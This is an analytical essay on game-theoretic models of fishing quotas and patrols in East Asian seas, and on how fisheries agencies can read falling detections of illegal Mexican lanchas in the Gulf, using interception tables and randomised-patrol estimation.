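In *Fisheries Management in Congested Waters* (Perry, 2021), the players are Japan, South Korea and China, which share the East China Sea. Each state chooses how many fishing quotas to issue and how much to spend on monitoring, such as port inspections. The number of patrol vessels is fixed. Fishers with quotas then fish wherever they earn most, at home or illegally abroad, and patrols make fishing abroad more expensive.

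| | Japan | South Korea | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotas if illegal fishing were impossible | 792 | 833 | 900 |
| Quotas in equilibrium | 989 | 1,185 | 1,596 |
| Net income if illegal fishing were impossible (US$ billion) | 0.376 | 0.417 | 0.486 |
| Net income in equilibrium (US$ billion) | 0.195 | 0.298 | 0.509 |

In equilibrium, all three states issue more quotas, and fish stocks fall by a third or more in each country's waters. Only China gains, because its fishers have the lowest costs and are assumed to resist patrols better. Perry also proves that no state benefits from spending on monitoring when each has one fishery. Inspections at a country's own ports mainly stop its own fishers from taking fish abroad.

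The model gives a rough idea of how patrols can shift fishing from one country's waters to another's. In the equilibrium, Chinese fishers use about 266 of their quotas in Japanese waters and 63 in South Korean waters. If Japan doubled its patrols and all quotas stayed the same, the model's equations imply that about nine of the 266 would leave Japanese waters, with roughly half going to South Korean waters and half back to China's. Total fishing would not change. Perry chose the parameters partly by judgement, so the small shift is weak evidence about the effect of real patrols. Perry also cites research that found a link between the number of patrol vessels per square kilometre and the level of illegal fishing.

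In *Analyzing the South China Sea Fishing Dispute as a Complex Game* (Perry, 2021), the main decision is how two sides, roughly China and its neighbours, divide their patrols among several disputed fisheries. A patrol raises costs for the other side's fishers and protects its own side's fishers from opposing patrols.

Small mistakes can have large effects in this game. In one example with three fisheries, Perry lets the two sides fall short of their best replies by an average of up to US$2 million. This is about 2 per cent of one side's equilibrium income, yet the highest income that side can then receive is 16 per cent above the lowest. In another example, which has no equilibrium, a tolerance of US$3.25 million leaves a gap of 29 per cent. A government can use a model of this kind to see that its income is at risk, but not to predict reliably what that income will be.

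### What a fall in detections means

Agencies usually judge patrols by how many illegal boats they detect, but detections depend on where patrols go as well as where fishers go. Suppose illegal fishers make 100 trips in a season, 60 to ground A and 40 to ground B. Patrol aircraft detect 80 per cent of the trips to A and never fly over B, so they record 48 detections. The next season, detections fall to 16, which could happen in at least three ways.

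| What changed | Trips to A | Trips to B | Share noticed at A | Detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First season | 60 | 40 | 80% | 48 |
| 40 trips cancelled (deterrence) | 20 | 40 | 80% | 16 |
| 40 trips moved to B (displacement) | 20 | 80 | 80% | 16 |
| Fewer flights (missed boats) | 60 | 40 | 27% | 16 |

The agency knows how much it flew, so it can probably rule out the last explanation. It can't distinguish the other two without looking at B.

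The Gulf poses a similar puzzle, because detections of lanchas more than halved in 2025 as US prosecutors began charging crews. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration cartel crackdown includes prosecuting illegal fishing in Gulf of America* reports that officials saw an initial dip in illegal fishing after the prosecutions began. The table shows interceptions and the red snapper recorded with them, from Morton's *Heartland District Enforcement Update* (2025).

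| Fiscal year | Interceptions | Red snapper (lb) | Snapper per interception (lb) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 87 | 12,524 | 144 |
| 2023 | 53 | 5,895 | 111 |
| 2024 | 57 | 12,376 | 217 |
| 2025 | 47 | 15,859 | 337 |

Interceptions fell much less than detections in 2025. Fewer crews may have come, leaving the Coast Guard more time to chase each one, or crews may have become harder to spot and the Coast Guard caught most of those it saw. The rise in snapper per boat doesn't settle the question either, because crews with little to gain may have stopped coming, or patrols may have caught boats later in their trips.

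Intercepted boats may not be typical, so these records may mislead an agency that uses them to learn what crews want. In its 2015 briefing, the U.S. Coast Guard put the usual catch at 800 to 1,500 pounds a trip, well above the average for intercepted boats in any of these years. Some crews were probably fishing for shark, and patrols may have caught others before they had finished.

The same briefing estimated that lanchas made 1,138 incursions a year in 2013 and 2014 and took about 1.5 million pounds of snapper over the two years. Its chart of sightings for 2008 to 2014 goes no higher than 160 a year, so the Coast Guard would have seen at most about 14 per cent of incursions. The estimate comes from a simulation based on where patrols had been, where crews liked to fish and how likely a patrol was to notice a boat. Analysts could adjust the number of arrivals, presumably until the simulated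 sightings matched the real ones. If patrols were half as likely to notice a boat as the analysts assumed, there would have been about twice as many incursions as estimated.

Randomised patrols could make such estimates more reliable, because the agency knows the probability that it patrolled each ground. If it covers a ground 20 per cent of the time and notices every boat while there, each sighting represents about five trips. Adding up these estimates over all grounds would show whether trips had stopped or only moved. This method requires some coverage of every ground, and it underestimates trips if crews stay in port when they see an aircraft take off.

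The main obstacle in the Gulf would be low coverage. Coverage averaged 1.6 per cent at the lowest level of effort in the COmPASS test, so one extra sighting in an average cell would add about 60 trips to the estimate. The radar balloon on the Texas border might give a steadier count within its range, since it doesn't move when the patrol plan changes.
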